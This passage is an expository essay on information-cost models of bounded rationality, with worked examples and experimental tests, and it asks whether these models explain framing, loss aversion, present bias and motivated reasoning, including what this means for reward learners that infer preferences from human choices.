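# Systematic human biases that information-cost models of bounded rationality fail to capture

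## The models, the four biases and the learner that relies on them

Information-cost models are theories of bounded rationality, the study of how people decide when time, attention and computing power are limited. In these models, a person chooses an action and an amount of information to maximise expected utility minus the cost of processing that information. The models explain errors while still assuming that people pursue their aims sensibly. Psychologists and behavioural economists have catalogued many errors that consistently go in one direction, and researchers disagree about how many of them an information cost can explain.

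Suppose a shopper chooses between two phone plans with the same service and picks the one that costs $10 more. She may have guessed because the charges were in different tables and saving $10 did not seem worth fifteen minutes of comparing them. Or she may have been drawn to the more expensive plan because it advertised a free first month, or because she already had it and leaving it felt like giving something up. Nobody can tell from a single choice which explanation is right. A clearer table would prevent most of her mistakes if she was guessing, but if she was drawn to the more expensive plan, she might understand the table perfectly well and still choose it.

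### Information and its price

Most of these models measure information in units from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy, the theory's measure of uncertainty, equals −Σ pi log pi for a quantity whose possible values have probabilities p1, p2 and so on. With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

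Mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty about one quantity when somebody learns another. If a friend tosses a fair coin and shouts the result through a closed door, and a listener hears it correctly nine times in ten, the listener's uncertainty about the toss falls from one bit to 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the toss and what the listener hears is therefore 0.53 bits. It would be one bit if the listener always heard correctly, and zero if the listener heard correctly only half the time.

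In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Christopher Sims (2003) modelled a person whose actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity, meaning that the mutual information between the channel's input and output has an upper limit. Everyday experience strongly supports the idea. Sims (2006) observed in *Rational Inattention* that most people encounter far more economically relevant information each day than they respond to, even when that information is freely available.

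Bits measure some kinds of effort badly. Gabaix points out in *Behavioral inattention* that the thousandth binary digit of the square root of 17 has the same entropy as a coin flip, yet somebody has to compute it. The entropy reflects only the effort of transmitting the digit. Sims makes a similar point about a drug company's chief executive, who gets one bit from a clinical trial or from stepping outside to see whether it is raining, if the odds are even beforehand, although the trial takes far more work. So a cost in bits describes the effort of a shopper comparing two final prices better than that of one who has to work out tiered charges for herself.

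### Two forms of the model

In rational inattention, the version most common in economics, the shopper begins with a prior, the probabilities she assigns to the possible states of the world before looking. Here the state is which plan is cheaper. She chooses what signals to receive about it, of any form and precision she likes. A signal arrives, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and she takes the action with the highest expected utility. Two signals that led to the same action would waste information, so at the optimum each action has a signal of its own, and her problem reduces to choosing how her actions depend on the state. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, write her objective as expected utility minus λ·I(a; x), where I(a; x) is the mutual information between her action a and the state x, and λ is the price of a unit of information. That second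 term is the Shannon cost. Matějka and McKay had derived the solution in 2015:

P(a|x) = P(a)·exp(U(a, x)/λ) / Σ P(a′)·exp(U(a′, x)/λ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. P(a) is the frequency with which she takes action a, averaged over states. It is part of the solution, not an input, and depends on her prior, the payoffs and λ.

Suppose each plan is equally likely to be the cheaper one, by $10, and λ is $5 per natural unit of information (about 1.44 bits). Then P(a) is one half for each plan, and she finds the cheaper one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. She processes a little under half a bit, which takes effort worth about $1.64, and her mistakes lose her about $1.19 on average. The extra effort of a more careful comparison would outweigh the savings, so her best strategy still leads her to choose the wrong plan 12 per cent of the time. If her prior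 favoured one plan, P(a) would favour it too, and she would choose as though that plan were worth a constant amount more in every state.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reached nearly the same formula from another direction. They start from a default policy, p0, the probabilities with which a person would act before evaluating the options, and charge her for moving away from it. Their axioms require that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depend only on the probability of what remains, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that improbable results cost more to bring about. Only a logarithmic cost fits, −(1/β)·log p. Their physical picture is a gas molecule roaming a box while a piston pushes it into one part: the smaller the part, the more work. The person then maximises

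Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β)·Σ p(a)·log[p(a)/p0(a)]

and the solution is p(a) ∝ p0(a)·exp(βU(a)). With the rationality coefficient β at zero she simply follows her default. As β grows without limit she always takes the best option. In between, β sets what *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes as an exchange rate between information and utility.

The default policy can affect choices considerably. Suppose the shopper is already on the more expensive plan and her default policy keeps it with probability 0.8. With β at 0.2 per dollar, which matches λ = $5, she now switches to the cheaper plan 65 per cent of the time instead of 88. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) shows that when the default policy equals her average frequency of each action, the average information cost of departing from it is exactly the mutual information.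 The two models then coincide, with β = 1/λ. No other default gives a lower average information cost. Rational inattention is thus the Ortega–Braun rule for someone whose habits have already adapted to her surroundings. Otherwise, an analyst can choose p0 to fit almost any steady lean, in which case the information cost explains little of the behaviour.

An old objection to all such models is that a person too limited to solve the original problem could hardly solve a harder one that includes an information cost. Ortega and Braun answer that she doesn't have to, because someone who draws options at random, keeps the best so far and stops when her resources run out will behave much as the formula describes, with β corresponding to the number of draws. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend rational inattention as an "as-if" model that fits repeated decisions best, since people can learn from experience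 where to look. They expect it to fit new and quick one-off decisions less well.

### A price or a ceiling

Sims's 2003 model set a ceiling on information, I(a; x) ≤ κ, rather than a penalty for each bit. It is a capacity model, meaning that the amount or kind of information a person can process is fixed and she cannot process more by making more effort. The two kinds of model hardly differ for a single decision. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) derives the same exponential rule from a bound on processing, with β set to satisfy the bound. Under a ceiling, λ becomes a shadow price, the value to the person of a little more capacity.

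The difference appears once circumstances change. If the amount at stake for the shopper rises from $10 to $20, then at a price of $5 per unit she buys more information and errs less. With a ceiling at her earlier half-bit or so, she still errs 12 per cent of the time, and an observer who fitted the priced model would conclude that her λ had doubled. Real cases may be less clean, because Sims treats capacity as a single pool that a person can divide among many tasks, so she might find the extra bits for her phone plan by neglecting her gas bill. A ceiling therefore links decisions that would be unrelated under a constant price. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a model of financial contagion that depends on this link. Investors with a fixed limit shift attention from a healthy market to a distressed one, and the trouble spreads, whereas with a constant price per unit the two markets would be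 independent.

### Four biases

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by redescribing the same options. For example, a cook might buy mince labelled 90 per cent lean but leave the same mince when it is labelled 10 per cent fat. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) compared frames to vantage points on a landscape. Which of two neighbouring mountains looks taller can depend on where the viewer stands, but their heights don't change, and a rational preference shouldn't change with the frame either. The frame a person adopts depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on her norms and habits.

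Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, by a factor ℓ greater than 1. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of people's reluctance to take a fair bet on a coin toss. With ℓ = 2, a toss to win or lose $100 has a value of ½·100 − ½·2·100, or −$50, so the person declines until the prize reaches $200. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on a reference point. A description can move that point, so loss aversion and framing often occur together.

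Present bias is extra weight on what happens now, so that people reverse their plans when the moment comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, virtually everyone would take the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. Ordinary impatience cannot produce the switch if a person discounts the future at a constant rate, because her preference between two dates is then the same whenever anyone asks. Their formula adds one number to constant discounting:

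u(now) + b·[δ·u(next period) + δ²·u(the period after) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, and b, which is below 1, multiplies all future costs and benefits. If δ is 1 and b is 0.8, the two jobs weigh 5.6 and 6.4 in February, when both are in the future, so the person prefers the shorter one. On 1 April the seven hours weigh a full 7 against 6.4 for the later job, so she delays. Some people foresee this reversal and others are surprised by it every time, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the two groups behave quite differently.

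Motivated reasoning is forming beliefs that lean towards what one wants to be true. For example, a driver who has three scrapes in a year might blame each on somebody else and still rate himself above average. Gabaix mentions that such beliefs might persist because people have to advocate for themselves at work and in courtship, and they do this better when they believe what they say. Ortega and Braun's formula can also describe this bias. If p0 is a person's initial belief and p is the belief she ends up with, a positive β shifts probability towards the outcomes she likes, and at very large β she believes only in the best one. The algebra is the same as for an information cost, but the undistorted belief p0 has zero information cost, so the driver does not save effort by overrating himself.

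Some economists hope to explain much of this within a single framework. Gabaix expresses a long list of biases in one form, where the perceived value is m times the true value plus (1 − m) times a default value, and m measures attention. Present bias fits this form if b is interpreted as inattention to the future. Gabaix calls this unification tentative and partly speculative, and leaves a full treatment of loss aversion to later work. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that rational inattention cannot replicate many behavioural findings.

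### The learner and what it should honour

The dispute has a practical side for anyone who builds a reward learner, a system that infers what a person wants from her choices, demonstrations or comparisons. People slip, so the designer cannot simply equate what they choose with what they want and has to assume some model of how they choose. For each candidate set of rewards, the learner computes how probable the observed choices would be under that model, and it favours the candidates that make them probable. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(β × reward). For two options A and B this gives

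P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are their rewards. This is the Ortega–Braun rule with a uniform default policy: if p0 is the same for every option it cancels. Ortega and Braun note the same relation to quantal response models, in which game theorists assign players Boltzmann choice probabilities. A designer need not have information costs in mind at all. In an older derivation that Gabaix sets out, a person perceives each option's value with random noise of a particular shape and picks whichever looks best, and the formula is identical. On either account the odds of a wrong choice depend only on how much worse the wrong option is.

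The Boltzmann model's uniform default is a substantive assumption, and in 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu found an awkward consequence of it. If a traveller is indifferent between a train and a bus, adding a second bus that differs only in colour lowers the model's probability of choosing the train from a half to a third. Under rational inattention the traveller has no reason to tell the buses apart, so Maćkowiak and colleagues get the sensible answer of a half for the train and a quarter for each bus. The shopper who habitually keeps her old plan causes a similar problem. A Boltzmann learner that had the right β and saw her switch 65 per cent of the time would estimate the cheaper plan's advantage at about $3 when it is $10. This mismatch between the assumed model of choice and the way people actually choose is called misspecification.

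Which human errors behave like savings on information, and what does a learner lose if its designer treats them all that way? The answer depends partly on where the designer puts a bias she has noticed. She can put it in the person's utility, as something the person cares about, or in the process that leads from utility to choice. Observed behaviour may not show which is correct. In a macroeconomic example from Gabaix, a consumer's spending follows last period's spending with weight h and current conditions with weight 1 − h. If the lag comes from a taste for the habitual, the consumer is already doing as well as she can. If it comes from stale information, the same spending path falls short of what she wants, and she would remove the lag if she could.

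Loss aversion shows why it matters whether a bias is placed in the utility function or in the decision process. If ℓ is part of the utility function, a person who turns down the coin toss has got what she wanted, so an assistant acting for her should turn it down too. On a complexity account, apparent anomalies of preference come from difficulty in working out what the options are worth. The refusal would then belong to the decision process, and the assistant might do better to accept. Gabaix sketches another process account, in which people have a pessimistic prior that the typical gamble loses money. Framing is harder to place in utility, since the person would have to care about the label on the mince as well as the mince.

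Experts are cautious about how to judge a person's welfare when she has present bias. If b is a misperception, Gabaix would judge outcomes by the preferences she would have without it. If b reflects a conflict between earlier and later selves, somebody has to decide how much each self counts. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the natural standard in most situations is the long-run view, meaning how a fully informed person would now want herself to behave in the future, though they admit that such comparisons are problematic in principle. A scheduling assistant that followed this standard would book the seven hours for 1 April and hold her to it. If its designer had instead made b part of her utility, the assistant would let her postpone the work that morning, and she would have to do eight hours on 15 April.

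## How errors should change with stakes and priors

If a person errs because looking harder is not worth the effort, a larger reward should make her look harder and a stronger prior should make her look less. We can work out both effects exactly in a guessing task with two possible states.

Suppose a screen shows 100 balls, either 51 red and 49 blue or 49 red and 51 blue. A player says which colour has the majority, and earns s if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Dean and Neligh (2017) used this kind of task in most of the experiments in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They set no time limit and charged nothing for looking, so a player could count the balls and never make a mistake. In the model, she makes mistakes because counting is too much trouble.

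### Raising the reward

When the two states are equally likely, the player has no reason to favour either answer, so each has an average frequency of one half. The halves cancel in Matějka and McKay's formula, and under a Shannon cost the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = exp(s/λ) / (1 + exp(s/λ))

That comes to 73 per cent when s equals λ, 88 per cent when s is 2λ and 99 per cent when s is 5λ. The phone shopper, with $10 at stake and λ at $5, was in the second case. The first gains in accuracy require little information. The player needs only 0.16 bits to get from 50 per cent to 73.

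The odds of a right answer are exp(s/λ), so every extra λ of reward multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. Caplin and Dean (2013) derived this rate in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* and pointed out how restrictive it is. Because λ is the only free parameter, a player's accuracy at one reward determines the predicted accuracy at every other. If a player answers correctly 73 per cent of the time for $5, then λ is $5, and the model predicts 88 per cent for $10 and 99 per cent for $25. If the same player managed only 80 per cent for $10, they would have responded to the higher reward, but more weakly than a Shannon cost allows.

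With a ceiling of 0.16 bits, by contrast, the player is right 73 per cent of the time whatever the reward, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the best use of her capacity. She may use it differently if the relative payoffs change. If a correct "red" earned ten times as much as a correct "blue", she would concentrate on not missing a red majority.

The stakes can also rise because a new option appears. Dean and Neligh use an example that goes back to Matějka and McKay. One bet pays 50 points whatever the colours. Another pays 40 if red has the majority and 55 if blue does. With even odds and λ at 12 points, knowing the majority is worth so little that the player takes the safe 50 every time. A third bet is then added that pays 100 if red has the majority and nothing otherwise. This makes it worthwhile to look, and she now takes the 40-or-55 bet, which she never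 chose before, in 99 per cent of rounds where blue has the majority. In a Boltzmann model, a new option can only reduce the probability of choosing the old ones.

### Tilting the prior

Now hold s at λ, go back to the plain guessing task, and tell the player that red has the majority in 60 per cent of rounds. She will say "red" more often. How much more depends partly on a rule that binds anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, whatever information costs her: her posterior beliefs, meaning her beliefs after looking, must average to her prior. In symbols,

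Σ P(a)·P(x|a) = P(x)

where the sum runs over her possible answers a, and P(x|a) is the probability of state x given that answer. If she could foresee that looking would leave her, on average, more confident of red than she is now, she would already have grounds for the extra confidence. She can decide how much to learn, but not which way the learning will move her on average.

It also depends on how sure she is when she answers. Under a Shannon cost, a red majority is exp(s/λ) times as probable when she says "red" as when she says "blue", and the same holds for a blue majority with the answers reversed. Only one pair of beliefs satisfies both conditions, and it makes her exp(s/λ)/(1 + exp(s/λ)) confident in either answer. The prior does not appear in this formula, so she is 73 per cent confident whichever answer she gives, just as she was at even odds. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration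 Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016) compares this with the drift-diffusion model in psychology, in which a person gathers evidence until her confidence reaches a fixed threshold and then answers.

If m is the share of rounds in which she says "red", the averaging rule requires 0.73m + 0.27(1 − m) = 0.60, which gives m = 0.72. She therefore says "red" in 72 per cent of rounds, although red has the majority in only 60 per cent. Her errors also become lopsided. She is wrong in about 13 per cent of the rounds with a red majority and 48 per cent of those with a blue majority, where her accuracy is close to chance.

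Each further percentage point on the prior adds about 2.2 points to her share of "red" answers, until the prior reaches 73 per cent and she says "red" every time. At 80/20 she does not look, because any information strong enough to change her answer would cost more than it was worth. She is then right in 80 per cent of rounds, more often than when she looked at even odds, but wrong in every round with a blue majority. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of attention unless the prior stays the same.

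Higher stakes make the player rely less on the prior. At 80/20 she starts looking once s exceeds 1.39λ. Below that she is wrong in every blue round, and at 2λ she is wrong in 53 per cent of them. For a player with a ceiling of 0.16 bits, information costs nothing up to the ceiling, so at 80/20 she would look and be right about 87 per cent of the time whatever the stakes.

When there are more options, the prior can remove some of them from consideration. Caplin, Dean and Leahy work through a case with ten products, exactly one of which is good and worth λ more than the rest. Each product is 80 per cent as likely to be the good one as the product before it. The buyer considers only the first three, although the good one is among the other seven 45 per cent of the time. Whichever she buys has about a 31 per cent chance of being good.

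### Tests that need no formula for the cost

These percentages all depend on the Shannon cost. Other tests hold for any information cost. They use how often a person takes each action in each state, which an experimenter can measure by repeating a problem many times. In problem i, let Pi(a, x) be the frequency with which state x occurs and she takes action a, and let ui(a, x) be her payoff.

No Improving Action Switches (NIAS) requires her to make the best use of whatever she has learned. For every action a that she takes and every other available action a′,

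Σ Pi(a, x)·ui(a, x) ≥ Σ Pi(a, x)·ui(a′, x)

where both sums run over the states. In words, if she went back over all the occasions when she chose a and chose a′ instead, she would not gain. With even odds in the guessing task, this asks only that she say "red" at least as often when red has the majority as when blue does. With uneven odds it asks for more. Consider a player at 80/20 who ignores the prior and is right 73 per cent of the time in each state. Blue majorities are so rare that when she says "blue" she is right only 40 per cent of the time, so she would do better to change every "blue" to "red". She fails the test, and no cost of looking can excuse her, because she could make the improvement without looking any harder.

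No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC) compares the information she uses in different problems. Suppose she is right with probability p1 when the reward is s1 and with probability p2 when it is s2, at costs K1 and K2 that the experimenter cannot see. If she chose her information well both times, then

s1·p1 − K1 ≥ s1·p2 − K2

s2·p2 − K2 ≥ s2·p1 − K1

Add the two lines and the costs cancel, leaving (s1 − s2)(p1 − p2) ≥ 0. Her accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. For more general problems, let G(i, j) be the most she could earn in problem i, before costs, with the information that her choices reveal in problem j. NIAC then requires, for any list of problems that share a prior,

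G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) + … + G(n, n) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 3) + … + G(n, 1)

so that she could not raise her total earnings by using one problem's information in another.

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives an example of behavior that fails NIAC. Two states are equally likely. Identifying state 1 pays 10 in both problems, while identifying state 2 pays 20 in one problem and 10 in the other. The person is right two-thirds of the time in the problem with the larger prize and three-quarters of the time in the other. Before information costs, she earns an average of 10 in the first and 7.5 in the second, or 17.5 in total. If she had used the better information in the problem with the larger prize, she would have earned 11.25 and 6.67, or 17.92 in total, at the same total information cost. The paper also proves the converse, that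 any data satisfying both NIAS and NIAC fit some information cost. This includes data from people who gather information step by step and decide as they go when to stop.

Fixed capacity has a stricter test, No Improving Switches (NIS), from Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. They assume that a person has the same set of ways to learn in every problem, and that she always uses the one that earns her most. What she earns in problem i must then be at least G(i, j) for every problem j:

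Σ Pi(a, x)·ui(a, x) ≥ G(i, j)

with the sum now over actions and states together. When i and j are the same problem this is just NIAS, and data that pass NIS always pass NIAC too. In the guessing task with even odds, the inequality has to hold in both directions between any two reward levels, so accuracy must be identical at all of them.

A player who is right 70 per cent of the time for $1 and 80 per cent of the time for $10 fails NIS, because she could have earned ten cents more per round in the $1 problem with the information she used for $10. She passes NIAC, because swapping the information between the problems would have gained her those ten cents but lost her a dollar per round in the $10 problem. Her behaviour is consistent with an information cost but not with a fixed capacity, unless she drew the extra attention from other tasks.

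### Costs with other responses to incentives

Dean and Neligh's players mostly responded to rewards less than a Shannon cost predicts, and economists have looked for costs that allow this. A large class, the posterior-separable costs, has the form

cost = Σ P(a)·T(γa) − T(μ)

where μ is the prior, γa is the person's posterior belief when she takes action a, and T is any strictly convex function. The Shannon cost is the case in which T equals −λ times the entropy. With even odds and a T that treats the two states alike, the player raises her confidence q until a little more would cost as much as it earned, which is where T′(q) = s. The shape of T therefore determines how she responds to the reward.

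Caplin and Dean's 2013 paper introduced generalised entropy costs, which add one parameter, ρ, to the Shannon cost. For two states, T has the second derivative

T″(q) = λ·[1/q^ρ + 1/(1 − q)^ρ]

and ρ = 1 gives back the Shannon cost. With a larger ρ, the last steps towards certainty become more expensive and accuracy climbs more slowly. With ρ below 1, a large enough reward makes complete certainty worth buying, which never happens under a Shannon cost. The table compares four players who are all right 73 per cent of the time at some starting reward, with even odds.

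| Reward | Fixed capacity | ρ = 2 | Shannon cost (ρ = 1) | ρ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Twice as large | 73% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Five times as large | 73% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

If T is the same at every prior, then under these costs, as in the Shannon model, a player who is 73 per cent confident in her answers at even odds will still be 73 per cent confident at 60/40. She stops looking once the prior passes 73 per cent. An experimenter can therefore test this whole class of costs by changing only the prior.

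Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, measures the response to incentives with an attention elasticity. This is the proportional change in a ratio as the payoff to a correct "red" rises, with the payoff measured in units of λ. The ratio is the probability of a red majority when the player says "red" divided by the probability of a red majority when she says "blue". Under a Shannon cost the ratio is exp(s/λ), so the elasticity is exactly one for every prior and every size of payoff, which is hard to believe of real people. If λ is $5, raising the reward from $1 to $6 multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and so does raising it from $1,000,000 to $1,000,005. Csaba proposes a family of costs, based on a different measure of the distance between probability distributions, in which the elasticity can vary and a person may learn some things with certainty.

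*Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) defines a still broader class that contains all the posterior-separable costs and many others. In this class too, how accuracy rises with the stakes depends on the curvature of a function the modeller chooses. The paper also addresses another weakness of the Shannon cost, which ignores how similar two states look. For the same λ and prior, the Shannon cost makes telling 49 red balls from 51 exactly as hard as telling 10 from 90. The paper's nested version lets a modeller group similar states and make those within a group harder to tell apart.

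### What would still refute the whole family

This flexibility weakens the prediction about stakes. A player who is right 73 per cent of the time for both $5 and $25,000 passes NIAS and NIAC, because further information may be so hard to get that neither reward justifies getting it. A player who guesses blindly for a million dollars also passes both. Without a particular cost function, the theory implies only that errors must not grow as the stakes rise.

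NIAC cannot compare behaviour at one prior with behaviour at another, because the cost of a given piece of information may depend on the prior in any way. A player could count every ball at 60/40 and none at 50/50 without contradicting the theory. Posterior-separable costs with a single T rule out this behaviour. Assuming that better information never costs less and that not looking costs nothing adds nothing that choices could test, because Caplin and Dean proved that if any information cost fits the data, so does one with both properties. Even when the data fit, they usually give only upper and lower bounds on how much more one way of looking costs than another.

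Some findings would still refute every information cost. One is accuracy that falls as the reward rises, with the task and the prior unchanged. Another is a NIAS failure like that of the player who ignored the prior. A third is a violation of the averaging rule, but choices alone cannot reveal it, because posteriors calculated from a player's answers and the true frequencies average to the prior whatever she was thinking. The experimenter has to ask her what she believes. If she knows that red has the majority in 60 per cent of rounds, but her stated probability of red after looking averages 70 per cent over many rounds, she is not updating by Bayes' rule, and no information cost can explain her stated beliefs.

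Bloedel and colleagues find that, within their own broad class of costs, a person never needs to use more actions than the number of states plus one. Someone betting on which of two colours is in the majority would never need more than three different bets, however many the experimenter offered. For posterior-separable costs, the limit in this example is two.

All these tests are most informative when the experimenter controls the payoffs and the prior. In the field, researchers seldom know either, and they may not observe the state. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, notes that models with sufficiently general information costs can produce the same choice probabilities as standard models in which people know exactly what they want and tastes vary. A researcher who sees only choices may therefore be unable to tell a shopper who did not look at the options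 from one with unusual tastes.

Choices can contradict information-cost models even when an analyst knows neither payoffs nor priors. Caplin and Dean give an abstract example, adapted here to sweets. One closed box holds chocolate and another holds liquorice, and a child may inspect them before choosing. Offered only these two, she always takes the left-hand box, whatever is in it. When someone adds an open box of chocolate, she always picks the closed box with chocolate in it. These later choices imply that she prefers chocolate and that inspection has no cost for her, since she could have taken the open box without inspecting the others. But then she should have inspected the boxes the first time too. No inspection cost can explain both sets of choices under any prior that gives each closed box some chance of holding the chocolate.

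## Why an information cost alone does not yield the four biases

An information-cost model contains payoffs, a prior and a cost or limit on information. It has no term for the wording of a question, a line between gains and losses, a special weight on the present or a wish that something were true. To derive any of the four biases from such a model, an economist has to add an assumption. Some of these assumptions merely restate the bias, while others lead to predictions that the bias alone would not suggest.

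### Framing and the default policy

Suppose two questionnaires describe the same choice between a sure option and a gamble in different words. If the states, payoffs, prior and λ are the same in both, the respondent faces the same maximisation problem twice, so the same solution, including the average frequencies P(a) in Matějka and McKay's formula, is optimal for both. The wording can affect the choice only when there is a tie, because someone who values both options equally loses nothing by taking one under the first description and the other under the second.

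Wording sometimes conveys information. If butchers print the lean percentage only on their better mince, a shopper should take the label into account, but then the two labels no longer describe the same states. Wording can also make a problem harder to solve. With a default that favours neither option, though, a harder description only moves choices closer to 50:50, so it can reduce a majority of 88 per cent to 60 per cent but cannot turn it into a minority.

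A modeller can get a full reversal by letting the default policy depend on the wording. Say that a description in terms of lives saved gives the sure option a default probability of 72 per cent, and a description in terms of deaths gives it 22 per cent. These are the shares of people who chose it in Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, about a disease that threatens 600 lives. If the sure option is better by d, people choose it with probability

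P(sure) = p0·exp(d/λ) / [p0·exp(d/λ) + 1 − p0]

When the options are equally good, 72 per cent choose the sure option under the first wording and 22 per cent under the second, a gap of 50 points. When the sure option is better by λ, the shares are 87 and 43 per cent, and when it is better by 3λ, they are 98 and 85 per cent, a gap of 13 points. The odds of choosing it under the first wording are always 9.1 times the odds under the second, so changing from the second wording to the first has the same effect as adding 2.2λ to the sure option's value. This gives a testable prediction that, with λ at $5, adding $11 to the sure option's value under the second wording would cancel the effect in any problem with these two defaults.

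If two options are equally good, however, raising the stakes does not change the gap, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves d at zero and the gap therefore stays at 50 points. In the disease problem, the sure programme saves 200 people and the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600, so the two are equally good to anyone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved. A framing effect that survived high stakes would count against the repair if the sure option were far better, but not in this case.

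The repair does not explain why describing outcomes as deaths should make the gamble the default. Gabaix says a general theory of defaults would be welcome, but he does not have one. For a few framing effects, he does have a rule that sets the default before anyone has seen people's answers. Gabaix suggests that people judging the probabilities of events on a list start by giving each event an equal share, then adjust part of the way towards the truth. Suppose cancer causes 20 per cent of deaths and people adjust halfway. If the list is "cancer" and "everything else", they put cancer at 35 per cent. If the list divides cancer into three types, their estimates for the three add up to 47.5 per cent.

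### Losses and the range of expected outcomes

Offer someone an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. On average the bet is worth $2.50. If she grasps the terms at a glance, she has nothing left to learn, and a pure cost model has her accept every time. If she finds the terms hard to evaluate, the Ortega–Braun rule with λ at $5 gives these acceptance rates:

| Win / lose | Even default | Default accepts 20% | Even default, ℓ = 2 |
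|---|---|---|---|
| $15 / $10 | 62% | 29% | 38% |
| $60 / $40 | 88% | 65% | 12% |
| $150 / $100 | 99% | 97% | 1% |

With ℓ = 2, the smallest bet is worth −$2.50 instead of +$2.50, so the last column mirrors the first. A cautious default can look like loss aversion when the amounts are small. Larger amounts override the default but make a loss-averse person refuse more firmly.

The pessimistic prior that Gabaix suggests works much like the cautious default. If a person expects a typical bet to lose $5 and gives the actual terms half the weight, the $15/$10 bet looks like a loss of $1.25. If she gives them a weight of 0.8, it looks like a gain of $1. So if higher stakes make her read the terms more carefully, they should also make her accept, unless her pessimism grows with the amounts.

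In *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, Woodford (2012) proposes a more ambitious fix based on research on vision. An eye that has adapted to a dim room can tell dim objects apart but is poor at comparing bright ones. Woodford supposes that people judge value similarly, distinguishing most finely among the outcomes they expect.

The result depends on the kind of limit. Let x be an outcome's true value, px the probabilities of the various impressions it can make on a person, and q a typical distribution of impressions, the same for every x. The divergence

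D(px‖q) = Σ px·log(px/q)

measures how far the impressions from x depart from the typical ones. Sims's ceiling applies to the average of D over all values, so a rare outcome can make a very unusual impression. Woodford applies the ceiling to each value separately. With a bell-shaped prior and a person who minimises her squared error, Sims's ceiling makes average perceived value a straight line, with every outcome shrunk towards the mean in the same proportion. The stricter ceiling produces an S-shaped curve that is steep near the mean and flattens out on both sides. The repair therefore needs a particular kind of capacity model, and the usual Shannon cost would not do.

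In prospect theory, people value gains and losses instead of final wealth. Two problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on the theory show how the curve can affect choices. In the first, a person has received 1,000 and chooses between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the second, she has received 2,000 and chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both problems, the sure option leaves her 1,500 better off than at the start, and the gamble leaves her 1,000 or 2,000 better off. Most people took the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second.

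Woodford assumes that people expect outcomes centred on 1,000 in the first problem and 2,000 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1,000 in both. With a capacity of half a bit, a person can form only three impressions of an outcome: about average, roughly 840 above average, or roughly 840 below it. In the first problem, all the outcomes are on the upper half of the perceived-value curve, which flattens as outcomes rise. Going from 1,500 to 2,000 therefore adds less perceived value than going from 1,000 to 1,500, so the sure option looks better. In the second problem, the outcomes are on the lower half, which gets steeper towards the mean, so the gamble looks better.

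So a single limit on processing produces both caution about gains and risk-taking about losses. It does not produce loss aversion. In Woodford's worked cases the curve φ is symmetric, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z). For someone who expects outcomes centred on no change, the $15/$10 bet has an average perceived value of

½·φ(15) + ½·φ(−10) = ½·[φ(15) − φ(10)]

This is positive because φ always rises, so on average the bet still looks better to her than declining. She might refuse if she had the pessimistic prior, expecting outcomes centred well below zero. Woodford acknowledges that the theory produces no kink at zero, and leaves open whether other priors or other penalties for error would make losses weigh more than gains.

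The theory makes new predictions. The reference point should follow what people expect, even when that differs from what they have. A worker who expected a bonus of about $500 should be disappointed by $300, even though it makes her richer. The curve should also straighten as capacity grows, and at 1.25 bits it is already nearly straight within one standard deviation of the mean. But researchers cannot easily observe expectations that come from a lifetime of choices, and Woodford admits that this makes clean tests difficult.

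*Toward an Information-Processing Theory of Loss Aversion* comes closer to explaining the asymmetry between losses and gains. It models a risk-neutral person who receives one signal about whether an outcome is above a threshold and another, imperfect signal about its size. In a simplified case, suppose outcomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and she learns only whether the outcome is above $20. Beforehand she expects $50. "Above" raises her estimate by $10, to $60, while "below" cuts it by $40, to $10. Bad news changes her estimate more because it is rarer and so more informative. With a threshold of $80, the asymmetry reverses. In the paper's own examples, loss aversion also appears only if the reference point is not too high, and it disappears when the signal about size is perfect. If loss aversion came from a preference that weighted losses by a fixed ℓ, it would not depend on the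 height of the reference point or the precision of the signal.

### Present bias and the value of fewer options

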